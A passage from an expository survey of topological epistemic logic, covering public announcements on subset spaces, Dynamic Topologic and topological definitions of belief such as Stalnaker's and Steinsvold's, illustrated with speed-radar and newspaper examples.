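While bₙ remains, an agent at aₙ could move to {aₙ, bₙ}, where KA and LB are both false. Once bₙ is gone, she can only move to {aₙ}, where KA is true, or to states that contain x, where LB is true. So φ is true exactly when some aₙ remains but bₙ does not, and it alternates between true and false forever as an agent at x learns more.

Closing this family under union stops the alternation. For example, after b₁ is removed, an agent at a₁ can now move to {a₁} ∪ {a₂, b₂}, where KA and LB are both false. Every state around x still contains complete pairs, so an agent at any aₙ can make a similar move, and φ is therefore false in every state around x.

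The same example shows that some bi-persistent sentences in intersection spaces are not equivalent to any world sentence. One is □◇φ ∧ □◇¬φ, which is true at x in the original family but false once unions are added. Adding unions never changes the truth value of a world sentence. Dabrowski and colleagues prove that in lattice spaces every bi-persistent sentence is equivalent to a world sentence. In arbitrary subset spaces, the only bi-persistent sentences are those equivalent to Boolean combinations of atoms.

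## Public announcements as a form of effort

The effort modality □ covers every way of gaining information without specifying which one is used. A policeman can find out that a car is speeding by using a more precise radar, or a colleague who already has one can tell him. Public announcement logic models messages of this kind. Interpreting it on topological spaces gives a clearer account of effort and more readable axioms for topologic.

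### Deleting worlds or shrinking the state

A public announcement is a truthful message that every agent hears and accepts. If there is only one agent, she just learns that the announced sentence is, or was, true. The formula [φ]ψ means "after an announcement of φ, ψ is true". In ordinary epistemic logic, [φ]ψ is true at a world x exactly when either φ is false at x, so nobody can truthfully announce it, or ψ is true at x in the model that remains after we delete every world where φ is false.

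Suppose a car is doing 51, and the policeman cannot tell whether its speed is 49, 50 or 51. If his colleague announces "the car is speeding" (P), this deletes 49 and 50, so the policeman then knows P. The announcement "the car is speeding and you do not know it" (P ∧ ¬KP) deletes the same two worlds. It is true when the colleague makes it but false afterwards, because the policeman now knows P. Logicians call such sentences *Moore sentences*, after G. E. Moore. Because of them, [φ]φ is not valid.

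Early proposals for subset spaces still modelled an announcement by deleting the worlds or information states that falsify it. According to van Ditmarsch, Knight and Özgün (2016), in *Announcement as effort on topological spaces*, this does not fit the idea of effort. Deletion changes the whole model, while effort only moves the agent to a smaller information state within it.

The difference affects what an agent can come to know. Suppose the car is doing exactly 50, the policeman's state is (46, 56), and someone announces Q, "the car is doing at most 50". If we delete all speeds above 50 and restrict every information state to the speeds that remain, his state becomes (46, 50] and he knows Q, which he could never have learned in the original model.

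Wáng and Ågotnes (2013) shrink the information state and leave the model unchanged. An announcement of φ takes the agent from (x, U) to (x, φᵁ), where φᵁ is the set of worlds y in U such that φ is true at (y, U). But φᵁ may not be one of the model's information states, in which case (x, φᵁ) is not an epistemic scenario and no sentence has a truth value there.

### Two preconditions

Wáng and Ågotnes avoid this difficulty by requiring, as a *precondition* of the announcement, that φ is true at (x, U) and φᵁ is an information state. If the precondition fails, [φ]ψ is trivially true for every ψ, even a contradiction.

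In *Topological Subset Space Models for Public Announcements*, Adam Bjorndahl argues that this precondition is too strong. His main example is the probe mentioned earlier, which you launched into a rectangular room that contains a target and a wall. The probe measures its distance from the sides of the room with some error, so the information states are open rectangles. A measurement might place it between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the south side and between 4 and 5.5 metres from the east side. Let B be the set of places from which the wall blocks the target, and let b be the sentence "the wall is blocking the target". The probe lands at x, well inside B, but you receive no measurement, so your scenario is (x, X).

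Suppose a third party has intercepted a measurement whose rectangle contains x and lies inside B. This person should be able to tell you that the wall is blocking the target. But B is not a rectangle, so Wáng and Ågotnes's precondition fails. It still fails if we add all unions of rectangles, which gives the usual topology of the plane, because B includes part of its boundary and so is not open.

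Bjorndahl requires only that x be in the interior of φᵁ. Some information state then contains x and lies inside φᵁ. The interior also serves as the agent's new state, so [φ]ψ is true at (x, U) when the following holds:

if x is in int(φᵁ), then ψ is true at (x, int(φᵁ)).

The third party can now announce b when the probe is at x. After the announcement, your state is int(B), the union of all the open rectangles inside B. You know that some measurement entails b, but not which one. Nobody can announce b at a point on the edge of B, where the wall only just blocks the target, because no measurement there entails b.

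An announcement can therefore convey more than its literal content, as Bjorndahl shows with a second example. Old records mention a tomb with a priceless jewel inside. You do not know whether the jewel was really there, or whether anyone has rediscovered the tomb, and the only way to learn about the jewel is to discover the tomb. There are four worlds:

- JD: there is a jewel, and someone has discovered the tomb.
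- J: there is a jewel, but nobody has discovered the tomb.
- D: there is no jewel, and someone has discovered the tomb.
- N: there is no jewel, and nobody has discovered the tomb.

The information states are {JD, D}, {J, N}, {JD}, {D} and their unions. The sentence j, "the jewel is in the tomb", is true at JD and J. Since {JD, J} is not an information state, Wáng and Ågotnes's precondition would prevent even an archaeologist who has seen the jewel from announcing j. The interior of {JD, J} is {JD}, so on Bjorndahl's account she can announce j at JD. After her announcement, you also know that someone has discovered the tomb, although j does not entail this. Nobody can announce "there is no jewel and the tomb is undiscovered", which is right, because nobody could have found this out.

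The three accounts give different results in the speed example. The table shows the effect of announcing Q, "at most 50", to a policeman in the state (46, 56), where the information states are the open sets of speeds.

| Account | If the car is doing 49 | If the car is doing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | His state becomes (46, 50] | His state becomes (46, 50] |
| Wáng and Ågotnes | Nobody can announce Q | Nobody can announce Q |
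| Bjorndahl | His state becomes (46, 50) | Nobody can announce Q |

At 49, a colleague with the reading (48, 50) can announce Q. At 50, no reading entails Q, so no colleague could have established it. The policeman can work this out, so his new state excludes 50.

His inference assumes that the speaker has only the kinds of evidence that the radar provides. The driver might know that her speed limiter stops the car at 50, and she could then announce Q at exactly 50. To represent this, we would have to make (0, 50] an open set. The topology must therefore include the evidence available to speakers as well as to the hearer. Bjorndahl suggests something similar when he considers reading the precondition as "φ is knowable by some third party".

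The precondition can be written as a sentence, int φ, which is true at (x, U) when x is in int(φᵁ). This is equivalent to ◇Kφ when φ is about the world, but not when φ is a Moore sentence. When the car is doing 51 and the policeman's state is (46, 56), P ∧ ¬KP is true exactly at speeds in (50, 56). This set is open, so the policeman's colleague can announce the sentence, although the policeman can never know it himself. Özgün suggests reading int φ in such cases as "one could come to know what φ used to express".

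### Eliminating announcements

Bjorndahl's logic has six *reduction axioms*, which make it possible to rewrite any sentence without announcements.

| Axiom | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| [φ]A ↔ (int φ → A), for atomic A | An announcement does not change the world |
| [φ]¬ψ ↔ (int φ → ¬[φ]ψ) | A possible announcement has exactly one result |
| [φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([φ]ψ ∧ [φ]χ) | Both sides concern the same new state |
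| [φ]Kψ ↔ (int φ → K[φ]ψ) | See below |
| [φ]int ψ ↔ (int φ → int [φ]ψ) | Any open set around x can shrink to fit inside the new state |
| [φ][ψ]χ ↔ [int φ ∧ [φ]int ψ]χ | One announcement can do the work of two |

For the axiom about K, suppose int φ is true at x. After the announcement, the agent knows ψ if ψ is true at every world in the new state int(φᵁ). The formula K[φ]ψ requires [φ]ψ to be true at every world in the old state U. But [φ]ψ is trivially true at worlds outside int(φᵁ), so the two conditions are the same.

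Applying the axioms from left to right moves an announcement past the other operators until it reaches an atom, where it disappears. For example, let d be "someone has discovered the tomb". The sentence [j]Kd becomes int j → K[j]d by the axiom for K, and then int j → K(int j → d) by the axiom for atoms. The final formula is true at JD when you know nothing about the tomb, because JD is the only world where int j is true, and d is also true there.

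Some of these steps make a sentence longer, so it is not obvious that the process ends. Bjorndahl proves that it does by assigning each sentence a number, c. An atom has the number 1, and ¬, K and int each add 1. A conjunction has the sum of its parts plus 1, and c([φ]ψ) is (c(φ) + 6) × c(ψ). The right side of each reduction axiom has a smaller number than the left. For [φ]A, the left side has c(φ) + 6 and the right side has c(φ) + 5.

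Every sentence is therefore equivalent to one that contains only K, int, ¬ and ∧. For these sentences, the S5 axioms for K, the S4 axioms for int and Kφ → int φ are together complete. The last axiom holds because if φ is true throughout U, then U is an open set that entails φ. Adding the six reduction axioms gives a complete system for announcements.

In ordinary epistemic logic, the same procedure leaves only K, but here int must also remain, because K cannot express it. Suppose there are two worlds, x and y, A is true only at x, and the agent's state is {x, y}. Then int A is true at x if and only if {x} is open. Whether {x} is open does not affect the truth of any sentence whose only modal operator is K. Announcements can express int, since int φ is equivalent to ¬[φ]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction.

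### Effort and arbitrary announcements

In 2008 Balbiani and colleagues added an operator to public announcement logic, written here as ⊡, that means "after every announcement". Van Ditmarsch and colleagues adapt it to topological spaces using Bjorndahl's announcements. The sentence ⊡φ is true at (x, U) when [ψ]φ is true there for every sentence ψ that does not contain ⊡. Without this restriction, the definition would be circular.

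□φ appears to be a stronger claim than ⊡φ, because it concerns every open set that contains x and lies inside U, while ⊡φ concerns only those that some sentence defines. Suppose P is the only atom, the car is doing 51, and the policeman's state is (46, 56). Announcements can change his state to (50, 56) or to (46, 50) ∪ (50, 56), or leave it unchanged. Effort can also change it to (50.5, 51.5) and infinitely many other states.

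But Baltag, Özgün and Vargas Sandoval (2017), in *Topo-Logic as a Dynamic-Epistemic Logic*, prove that ⊡ and □ are equivalent on topological models with one agent, so replacing every ⊡ in a sentence with □ never changes its truth value.

The proof uses normal forms like those of topologic, which reduce the question to sentences of the form

◇(π ∧ Kπ′ ∧ Lπ₁ ∧ … ∧ Lπₙ)

where π, π′ and each πᵢ are again world sentences. If any smaller state makes the part in brackets true, so does the one that results from announcing π′. It is the largest open set inside U where π′ is true throughout, so it includes every other candidate and the worlds that make each πᵢ possible.

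For example, moving to (48, 49) ∪ (50.5, 51.5) lets the policeman rule out E, "exactly 50", without finding out whether the car is speeding. Announcing ¬E takes him to (46, 50) ∪ (50, 56), where he can also rule out E but still doesn't know whether the car is speeding.

The theorem is about what the language can express, so it does not imply that announcements can teach the policeman everything that a radar can. With P as the only atom, no announcement can tell him that the speed is between 50.5 and 51.5, but no sentence of the language can describe this difference between announcements and the radar. The argument also works only if the information states are closed under union, and the corresponding result about expressive power fails when there are several agents.

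### Dynamic Topologic

Baltag and colleagues combine K, □, int and announcements in a single logic, *Dynamic Topologic*. They prove that on topological models its language is *co-expressive* with each of the following, meaning that every sentence of one has an equivalent in the other:

- K and □, the language of topologic;
- K and int;
- K, int and announcements;
- K, int, announcements and ⊡.

Topologic can therefore already express everything in the larger language. The equivalence with K and int also makes it easier to prove that topologic is decidable, because every sentence of topologic translates into the logic of K and int, which has the finite model property by a standard filtration argument.

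The larger language allows more readable axioms. Dynamic Topologic has the axioms for K and int given above, standard principles for announcements, and just two principles for effort:

- *Elimination:* [φ]□θ → [φ ∧ ρ]θ, for any sentence ρ.
- *Introduction:* from ψ → [φ ∧ p]θ, infer ψ → [φ]□θ, provided that the atom p does not occur in ψ, φ or θ.

If φ is a tautology, elimination becomes □θ → [ρ]θ, which means that what holds after every effort holds after any particular announcement. The introduction rule then lets us infer ψ → □θ from ψ → [p]θ, where p stands for an arbitrary piece of evidence. This is like proving something for an arbitrary number and concluding that it holds for all numbers.

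To see that this simpler rule is sound, suppose ψ is true and □θ is false at (x, U). Then θ is false at (x, V) for some open set V that contains x and lies inside U. Since p does not occur in ψ or θ, we can make p true exactly on V without changing the truth value of either. Announcing p then shrinks the open set from U to V, and θ is false at (x, V), so ψ → [p]θ is not valid.

These principles make it easy to derive the cross axiom, K□φ → □Kφ. Let p be an atom that does not occur in φ.

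1. □φ → [p]φ, by elimination.
2. K□φ → K[p]φ, by the rules for K.
3. K[p]φ → [p]Kφ, by the reduction axiom for K.
4. K□φ → [p]Kφ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. K□φ → □Kφ, by introduction.

The persistence axiom, A → □A, is even easier to derive. The reduction axiom for atoms yields A → [p]A, and the introduction rule then gives A → □A. The union axiom also becomes a theorem. Dynamic Topologic has more axioms than topologic, so it is simpler only in that each axiom is short and has a clear meaning. This still seems an improvement, since the union axiom is hard to understand without working through its proof.

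Baltag and colleagues misstate the derived law for int as [φ]int ψ ↔ (int φ → [φ]ψ), omitting the int before [φ]ψ. If φ is a tautology, their version would make every true sentence announceable, including Q at 50. Özgün gives the correct law, as in the table above.

The introduction rule also improves on earlier axioms for ⊡ on topological spaces, which used a rule with infinitely many premises. Balbiani and colleagues proposed a similar rule with a new atom for ordinary arbitrary announcements, but it was later found to be unsound with several agents. The introduction rule is sound for □ because changing what p means does not change which open sets exist, though it can change which sets an announcement can pick out.

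Announcements also help with the completeness proof. On arbitrary subset spaces, the obstacle was that a complete theory does not determine a world and a set. In Dynamic Topologic, the announcement that leads to a set can serve as its name. The worlds of the canonical model are complete theories that, roughly, contain ⟨p⟩φ for some atom p whenever they contain ◇φ. Here ⟨p⟩φ, short for ¬[p]¬φ, means that someone can announce p and that φ is true afterwards. For each sentence α, the theories that contain int α form an information state. The main lemma is that φ is true at a theory T in this state exactly when T contains ⟨α⟩φ.

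These information states are closed under finite unions and intersections but perhaps not under infinite unions. The last step adds the missing unions, which does not change the truth value of sentences that contain only K and int. Every other sentence is equivalent to one of these both before and after the addition, so its truth value does not change either. Like the older proofs, this step relies on normal forms. But the worlds and information states come directly from the theories of the logic, whereas Dabrowski and colleagues' short proof takes its worlds from the canonical model of S4.

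### Changes that do not shrink the state

In the Moss–Parikh semantics, effort can only remove worlds from U, and never the actual one, so the semantics cannot represent someone accepting false information and later correcting it. If a car is doing 51 and a policeman trusts a faulty radar that shows 40 to 45, he rules out the true speed. The pair (51, (40, 45)) is not an epistemic scenario, because 51 is not in the interval. When he learns of the fault, he has to restore 51 as a possibility, but effort cannot add worlds to U.

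In *Update Using Subset Logic*, Georgatos proposes a logic in which change need not shrink the state. In his example, an agent outside a room knows that one of two cubes, one red and one blue, is on the table and the other is on the floor. She then tells a robot to put the red cube on the floor. If the red cube was already there, nothing changes. If it was on the table, both cubes are now on the floor. She therefore has to consider a world she had ruled out. She has learned that the red cube is on the floor, but she no longer knows that exactly one cube is there.

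His models have a relation R that connects each world to the worlds it could turn into. The agent's new state, Uᴿ, contains every world that R reaches from some world in U. The sentence □φ is true at (x, U) when φ is true at (y, Uᴿ) for every y that R reaches from x. So □ now describes one particular change, not every possible effort. The cross axiom remains valid, but persistence does not, because facts about the cubes can change. Georgatos adds the axiom ◇Kφ → K□φ, which is valid because the new state is the same whichever world in U is actual. He proves the resulting logic complete and decidable. If each action has its own relation, an ordinary observation V can also be represented by a relation that connects each world in V only to itself.

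This logic works well for a changing world but less well for correcting mistakes. Uᴿ depends on each world in U separately, so a larger starting state can never lead to a smaller result, but in revision it can. Suppose the policeman intersects a new reading with his current state if they overlap, and otherwise keeps only the new reading. Given the reading (44, 52), he should move from (40, 43) to (44, 52), but from the larger state (40, 45) to the smaller state (44, 45). No single relation for this reading can produce both results. The logic also requires the actual world to still belong to U, so it has no scenario for the policeman's original mistake.

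Another response is to reserve U for evidence that is certain and to represent revisable opinions with a separate belief operator. A policeman in the state (46, 56) might presume that the car is within the limit. If a finer reading then narrows the state to (50.5, 51.5), he gives up this belief, and no discarded speed has to return to U. *Topo-Logic as a dynamic-epistemic logic (toward a logic for Learning Theory)* (Özgün and Vargas Sandoval, 2017) describes a variant of Dynamic Topologic that covers belief and learning as well as knowledge. Any such approach needs a definition of belief that allows for error and still works after an announcement, and some topological definitions do not meet both conditions.

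## Belief defined by limit points and closure

Knowledge in the interior sense is always true, but belief can be false and must still be consistent. The usual aim is therefore KD45, which has axioms D, 4 and 5 but not T. The definitions in this section start from the interior semantics and relax it slightly. As before, ★ stands for knowledge in the interior sense, and B now stands for belief.

### Ignoring the actual world

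Steinsvold (2007), in *Topological Models of Belief Logics*, changes the interior clause so that the agent believes P at x when some open set U contains x and P is true at every point of U except perhaps x.

A world x is a *limit point* of a set A if every neighbourhood of x contains a member of A other than x. The set of all limit points of A is its *derived set*. Under this definition, the agent believes P at x exactly when x is not a limit point of the complement of P.

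When the car's speed is 51, the policeman believes that it is over 50, and when it is 49, he believes that it is not. When the speed is exactly 50, he believes neither, but he falsely believes that the speed is not exactly 50.

Distribution holds in every space. Steinsvold shows what the other axioms require:

- D holds if no single world is an open set. If {x} were open, the agent would believe everything at x, because no other world in {x} could make a proposition false.
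- 4 holds if every derived set is closed.
- 5 holds if every derived set is open.

The line meets the first two conditions but not the third, since the set of limit points of (50, ∞) is [50, ∞). Axiom 5 therefore fails at 50 for belief, as it does for knowledge.

All three conditions hold for the natural numbers with the *cofinite* topology, whose nonempty open sets are those that omit only finitely many numbers. The numbers can represent tickets in an infinite lottery where an agent can learn only that certain tickets, finitely many at a time, have not won. Every number is a limit point of every infinite set, and no number is a limit point of a finite set, so the only derived sets are the whole space and the empty set. Whichever ticket has won, the agent believes P exactly when P is true of all but finitely many tickets. In particular, she believes of each ticket that it has not won. Any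 finite number of her beliefs are consistent with each other, but all her beliefs together cannot be true.

### Two objections to the limit-point definition

The agent always has a false belief about the lottery, because she believes of the winning ticket that it has not won. In every model, the agent at world x falsely believes "the actual world is not x", because this proposition contains every world in any neighbourhood of x except x itself. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues call this the "necessity of error" in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*. Their example is a coin toss with only two worlds, heads and tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent believes that it landed tails, even if she is looking at it.

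Steinsvold defends this consequence. If a world settles every question, the proposition that it is the actual world expresses all truths. The philosopher Patrick Grim argues that the idea of a totality of truths is incoherent. If he is right, a rational agent could never treat such a proposition as possible.

Steinsvold considers two simpler defences but rejects both. The first is that no finite mind could have a complete set of beliefs, but these agents already believe every logical truth, so practical limits are irrelevant. The second is that no finite sentence could describe a whole world, but then no finite sentence could express the negation of that description, which the agent is supposed to believe.

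Even if Grim is right, his argument applies only to worlds that settle every question, and neither "heads" nor a speed does that. The result is less odd for speeds, since most people would bet against any exact speed.

The other objection is that Steinsvold's definition makes every true belief knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases where someone has a justified true belief without knowledge. In a similar case, from Bertrand Russell, a person reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Steinsvold's definition rules out such cases. Suppose the agent believes P at x, so P is true throughout U except perhaps at x. If P is also true at x, it is true throughout U, and she knows it. Therefore ★φ is equivalent to φ ∧ Bφ.

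### Belief as possible knowledge

In 2006 Robert Stalnaker proposed defining belief in terms of knowledge. By belief he meant subjective certainty, a strong kind of belief that the agent cannot tell apart from knowledge. His system combines S4 for knowledge with five principles for belief. *A Topological Approach to Full Belief* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2018) gives his idea a topological form.

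| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | She never believes both φ and its negation |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → ★Bφ | If she believes φ, she knows that she does |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → ★¬Bφ | If she does not believe φ, she knows that she does not |
| Knowledge implies belief | ★φ → Bφ | She believes whatever she knows |
| Full belief | Bφ → B★φ | If she believes φ, she believes that she knows it |

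These principles determine what belief is. First, suppose she believes φ.

1. Bφ → B★φ, by full belief.
2. B★φ → ¬B¬★φ, by consistency.
3. ¬B¬★φ → ¬★¬★φ, because knowledge implies belief.

So if she believes φ, then for all she knows, she knows φ. For the converse, suppose she does not believe φ.

1. ¬Bφ → ★¬Bφ, by negative introspection.
2. ★¬Bφ → ★¬★φ, because anyone who does not believe φ does not know it either.

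So if she does not believe φ, she knows that she does not know it. Together, the two arguments prove

Bφ ↔ ¬★¬★φ

Belief is therefore the epistemic possibility of knowledge. If we replace B with ¬★¬★ in the consistency principle, we get axiom .2, so Stalnaker's logic of knowledge is S4.2. His logic of belief is KD45.

In a topological space, ★ is the interior and ¬★¬ is the closure, so the agent believes P at the points in the closure of the interior of P. In other words, she believes P at x when every observation true at x is compatible with her knowing P. Baltag and colleagues prove that if we interpret ★ and B as operations on sets of worlds, Stalnaker's principles are all valid only if ★ is the interior and B is the closure of the interior for some extremally disconnected topology.

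This result also covers Steinsvold's definition wherever it yields KD45. In those spaces derived sets are both open and closed, so the set of worlds where the agent believes P is also open and closed, which gives both introspection principles. By axiom 4, an agent who believes φ also believes that she believes it. She therefore believes φ ∧ Bφ, which is ★φ on this definition, so full belief holds. Knowledge implies belief, and consistency is axiom D. By Stalnaker's derivation, the two definitions therefore agree on these spaces, and the agent in the lottery has the same beliefs under both, including the false one.

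The new definition's advantage is that it also yields KD45 on other spaces. For example, if {heads} and {tails} are both open, an agent who sees the coin believes the truth about it and nothing false.

### Contradictory beliefs at 50

The new definition does not work on the real line. Let P be "over 50" and Q "at most 50", as before. P is open, and its closure is [50, ∞), so the policeman believes P at 50. The interior of Q is (0, 50), whose closure in the space of speeds is (0, 50], so he believes Q at 50 as well. He therefore believes two contradictory propositions. He does not believe their conjunction, because the interior of the empty set is empty, so distribution fails here too. Positive introspection also fails, since he believes P at 50 but not at speeds just below 50. Stalnaker's other three principles hold in every space.

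Extremally disconnected spaces remove the contradiction because disjoint open sets in them have disjoint closures. To see this, let U and V be disjoint open sets. V is disjoint from the closure of U, because V is a neighbourhood of each of its worlds and contains no world in U. In an extremally disconnected space the closure of U is also open, so by the same argument it is disjoint from the closure of V. An agent therefore cannot believe both φ and ¬φ at a world x, because x would then be in the closures of two disjoint open sets, the interior of φ and the interior of ¬φ.

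Gougeon, in *Basing Belief on Quasi-Factive Evidence*, explains this condition in terms of evidence. He calls an open set *quasi-factive* at x if x is in its closure, so that no true observation rules it out. An agent believes P when some quasi-factive evidence entails P. At 50, the intervals (50, 52) and (48, 50) are both quasi-factive but contradict each other. Gougeon proves that a space is extremally disconnected exactly when quasi-factive pieces of evidence never conflict in this way.

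This excludes nearly all examples based on measurement. Suppose that, in a space whose topology comes from a distance, some world x is not an open set by itself. Then some sequence of other worlds approaches x, and we can put small balls around them that do not overlap and that shrink towards x. The unions of the odd-numbered and even-numbered balls are disjoint, but x is in the closure of both. Such a space is therefore extremally disconnected only if it is discrete, in which case the agent is omniscient.

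The definition also allows an agent to hold a false belief only if no observation can correct it. If some observation at x entails that P is false, then x is not in the closure of the interior of P, and the agent does not believe P there. For example, a policeman with the reading (46, 56) may presume that a car doing 51 is within the limit, but this does not count as belief, because a finer reading would refute it. Like ★, B depends on all the observations available, whether or not the agent has made them.

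### True belief without knowledge

In some extremally disconnected spaces, an agent can have a true belief that is not knowledge. *On the Gettier Problem for Topological Logic of Knowledge and Belief* uses an example of Özgün's with three worlds, 1, 2 and 3. The open sets are {2}, {1, 2}, the whole space and the empty set. Let A be true at 2 and 3. The interior of A is {2}, and the closure of {2} is the whole space, so the agent believes A at every world. At 3 her belief is true, but she does not know A, because the only open set containing 3 is the whole space.

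Her belief at 3 lacks stability. Baltag and colleagues prove that, for atomic sentences, an agent knows A exactly when she would still believe it after any true announcement, where an announcement deletes the worlds in which it is false. Knowledge is then a belief that no truth can defeat, as several philosophers proposed in response to Gettier. Suppose someone at 3 announces "you do not know A". This deletes world 2, and {1} becomes an open set whose closure is {1, 3}. The agent now believes that A is false, although it is still true.

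But in some extremally disconnected spaces, knowledge and true belief coincide. *On the Gettier Problem for Topological Logic of Knowledge and Belief* shows how to turn any extremally disconnected space into one of these by adding to the open sets every set that lies inside the closure of its interior. The new space is still extremally disconnected and the agent's beliefs are the same, but all her true beliefs now count as knowledge. In the example, {2, 3} becomes open, so she knows A at 3. Stalnaker's principles therefore do not settle whether knowledge is more than true belief, while Steinsvold's definition implies that it is not.

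### An announcement that creates a contradiction

Deleting worlds can also destroy extremal disconnectedness. Baltag and colleagues show this with an abstract four-world example. We can interpret it as a story about someone who has read two newspaper reports. If a report is true, some observation can establish this, but no observation can establish that a report is false.

| World | First report | Second report | Smallest open set containing the world |
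|---|---|---|---|
| a | False | False | {a, b, c, d} |
| b | True | False | {b, d} |
| c | False | True | {c, d} |
| d | True | True | {d} |

Every nonempty open set contains d, so the closure of any nonempty open set is the whole space. The space is therefore extremally disconnected. The reader believes exactly what is true at d, whichever world is actual, so she believes both reports.

Suppose that a is the actual world, so both reports are false, and someone truthfully announces "at least one of the reports is false". The announcement deletes d. In the remaining space, {b} and {c} are open, and a is in the closure of both. The first report is true throughout {b} and false throughout {c}, so the reader now believes both that it is true and that it is false.

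The contradiction depends on treating an announcement as deleting worlds. On Bjorndahl's account, nobody could make this announcement, because no observation entails that a report is false. The announcements his account permits leave an open set of worlds, and an open subspace of an extremally disconnected space is extremally disconnected, so the contradiction doesn't arise. However, this also means that nobody can correct the reader's mistake.

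### Restricting the spaces further

One way to keep deletion is to allow only *hereditarily* extremally disconnected spaces, in which every subspace is extremally disconnected. The lottery space is an example. Baltag and colleagues show that the logic of belief is still KD45 on these spaces, but the logic of knowledge becomes S4.3, which adds the following axiom to S4:

★(★φ → ψ) ∨ ★(★ψ → φ)

They argue that S4.3 is the smallest strengthening of S4.2 that still holds after states are deleted, so if an agent's knowledge satisfies S4.2 after every announcement, it must satisfy S4.3 from the start.

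The example of the two newspaper reports gives a reason to doubt this axiom. Let φ be "the first report is true" and ψ "the second report is true". For all the reader knows at a, she could be at b, where she knows φ but ψ is false, or at c, where she knows ψ but φ is false. The new axiom excludes this combination, although it seems normal for anyone who relies on two independent sources. Gougeon also objects that the axiom has no clear epistemic meaning and no justification apart from solving this problem.

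The restriction works better as part of a theory of *conditional belief*. Bᵠψ means that if the agent learned φ, she would believe that ψ had been true beforehand. Baltag and colleagues define it in terms of knowledge:

Bᵠψ ↔ ★(φ → ¬★¬(φ ∧ ★(φ → ψ)))

The right side means she knows that if φ is true, then for all she knows, φ is true and she knows that φ implies ψ. They also consider a simpler definition, the closure of φ ∧ ★(φ → ψ), but under it she doesn't believe φ conditionally on φ when she already knows that φ is false. With the definition above, she believes a contradiction conditionally on φ in that case, so she knows φ exactly when she believes a contradiction conditionally on ¬φ.

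In the newspaper example, conditional belief differs from belief after an announcement. Let φ be "at least one of the reports is false". Before the announcement, the reader at a believes, conditionally on φ, neither that the first report is true nor that it is false. If someone then announces φ, she believes both that it is true and that it is false. In hereditarily extremally disconnected spaces, her conditional beliefs about the facts always match what she will believe about them after the announcement.

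Hereditarily extremally disconnected spaces also fit the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Suitable versions of its first seven postulates hold for conditional belief in every topological space, provided the consistency postulate covers only information that the agent does not already know to be false. The eighth postulate requires an agent to believe θ on learning both φ and ψ if, on learning φ alone, she would believe that ψ implies θ and would not reject ψ. This can fail even in extremally disconnected spaces, but it always holds in hereditarily extremally disconnected ones.

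### Taking the interior once more

The other repair keeps all topological spaces and changes the definition of belief. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Full and Weak Belief*, define belief in P as the interior of the closure of the interior of P. In extremally disconnected spaces this agrees with the original definition, because the closure of the interior is already open.

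At 50 the policeman now believes neither P nor Q. The closure of P is [50, ∞), whose interior, (50, ∞), excludes 50. After the announcement about the newspapers, the reader at a also suspends judgement on the first report, since the closure of {b} is {a, b}, whose interior is {b}.

Beliefs are now consistent in every space. Suppose U and V are disjoint open sets and some open set W around x lies inside the closures of both. Since x is in the closure of U, W meets U. The overlap of W and U is then a nonempty open set inside the closure of V, so it meets V. But U and V are disjoint, so this is impossible. Deleting worlds therefore never produces contradictory beliefs.

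Baltag and colleagues also have a formal reason for choosing this operator. Apart from knowledge itself, it is the only nontrivial combination of interior and closure that satisfies distribution in every space. The logic of knowledge is then S4, and the logic of belief is wKD45, which replaces axiom 5 with a weaker one:

¬Bφ → ¬B¬B¬Bφ

If the agent does not believe φ, she need not believe that she lacks this belief, but she does not rule out that she believes she lacks it. Axiom 5 itself fails for the policeman at 50.

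Baltag and colleagues describe the new operator as patching up cracks in open sets. For example, the interior of the proposition "the speed is 70, or it is between 40 and 60 but not exactly 50" excludes 70. The closure of that interior is [40, 60], whose interior is (40, 60). The policeman therefore believes the proposition when the speed is 50, although it is then false, and does not believe it when the speed is 70, although it is then true.

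Their first objection to Steinsvold therefore also applies to their own definition on the line. If the actual speed is x, all the other speeds form an open set whose closure is the whole space, so the policeman always believes that the speed is not x. Unlike Steinsvold's definition, theirs does not force such an error in every model, as the coin example shows. Their definition also separates knowledge from true belief on the line. At 50, the policeman correctly believes that the speed is not 51, 50½, 50⅓ or any other speed of the form 50 + 1/n. But he does not know this, because every interval around 50 contains some of those speeds.

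Three topological operations in a row are hard to interpret, but Gougeon finds an equivalent condition that resembles a debate. The agent believes P when, for every quasi-factive piece of evidence, there is a stronger quasi-factive piece that entails P. Whatever her opponent argues, she can reply with more specific evidence for P. At 50, the policeman cannot do this for "over 50", because no evidence stronger than (48, 50) supports it.

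Gougeon applies this condition to a man, David, who is looking at two clocks. A working clock ticks, from which David can tell that it is reliable, and he tends to trust clocks in general. There are three cases.

- If at least one clock works, David knows the time.
- If both have stopped but show the same time, he believes that this is the time. He may be right, but he does not know it.
- If both have stopped and show different times, he has no belief about what time it is.

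In the third case, defining belief as the closure of the interior would make David believe both times at once, so suspending judgement is a clear improvement. Gougeon concludes that real evidence can conflict and that we should not restrict belief to extremally disconnected spaces. But in Gougeon's model, David does not know that he has no belief about the time. For all he knows, the first clock works, in which case he would know the time. This is harder to accept, since people who suspend judgement can usually tell that they are doing so.

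The choice of operator also depends on which of Stalnaker's principles one keeps. Mormann shows that in a weaker version of Stalnaker's system, the same knowledge operator is compatible with many different belief operators. Özgün calls the definition of belief as the closure of the interior only "an initial attempt". Later definitions recover KD45 without restricting the spaces, either by requiring P to contain a dense open set or by revising Stalnaker's principles to distinguish what the agent knows from what she could know.

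## Belief and knowledge based on evidence

The Moss–Parikh semantics cannot represent a policeman who trusts a faulty radar, and the definitions of belief that use closure allow a false belief only if no observation could correct it. To represent ordinary mistakes, a model has to allow false pieces of evidence.

### Evidence that can be false

Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit introduced evidence models in 2011. An *evidence model* has a set X of worlds, those the agent cannot rule out with certainty, and a family of nonempty subsets of X, including X itself, called her *pieces of evidence*. A piece of evidence need not contain the actual world, and two pieces can be disjoint. In *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (2022), Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues count default assumptions and biases as evidence, as well as measurements and testimony. The agent has the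 same pieces of evidence at every world, so she is never unsure what her evidence is.

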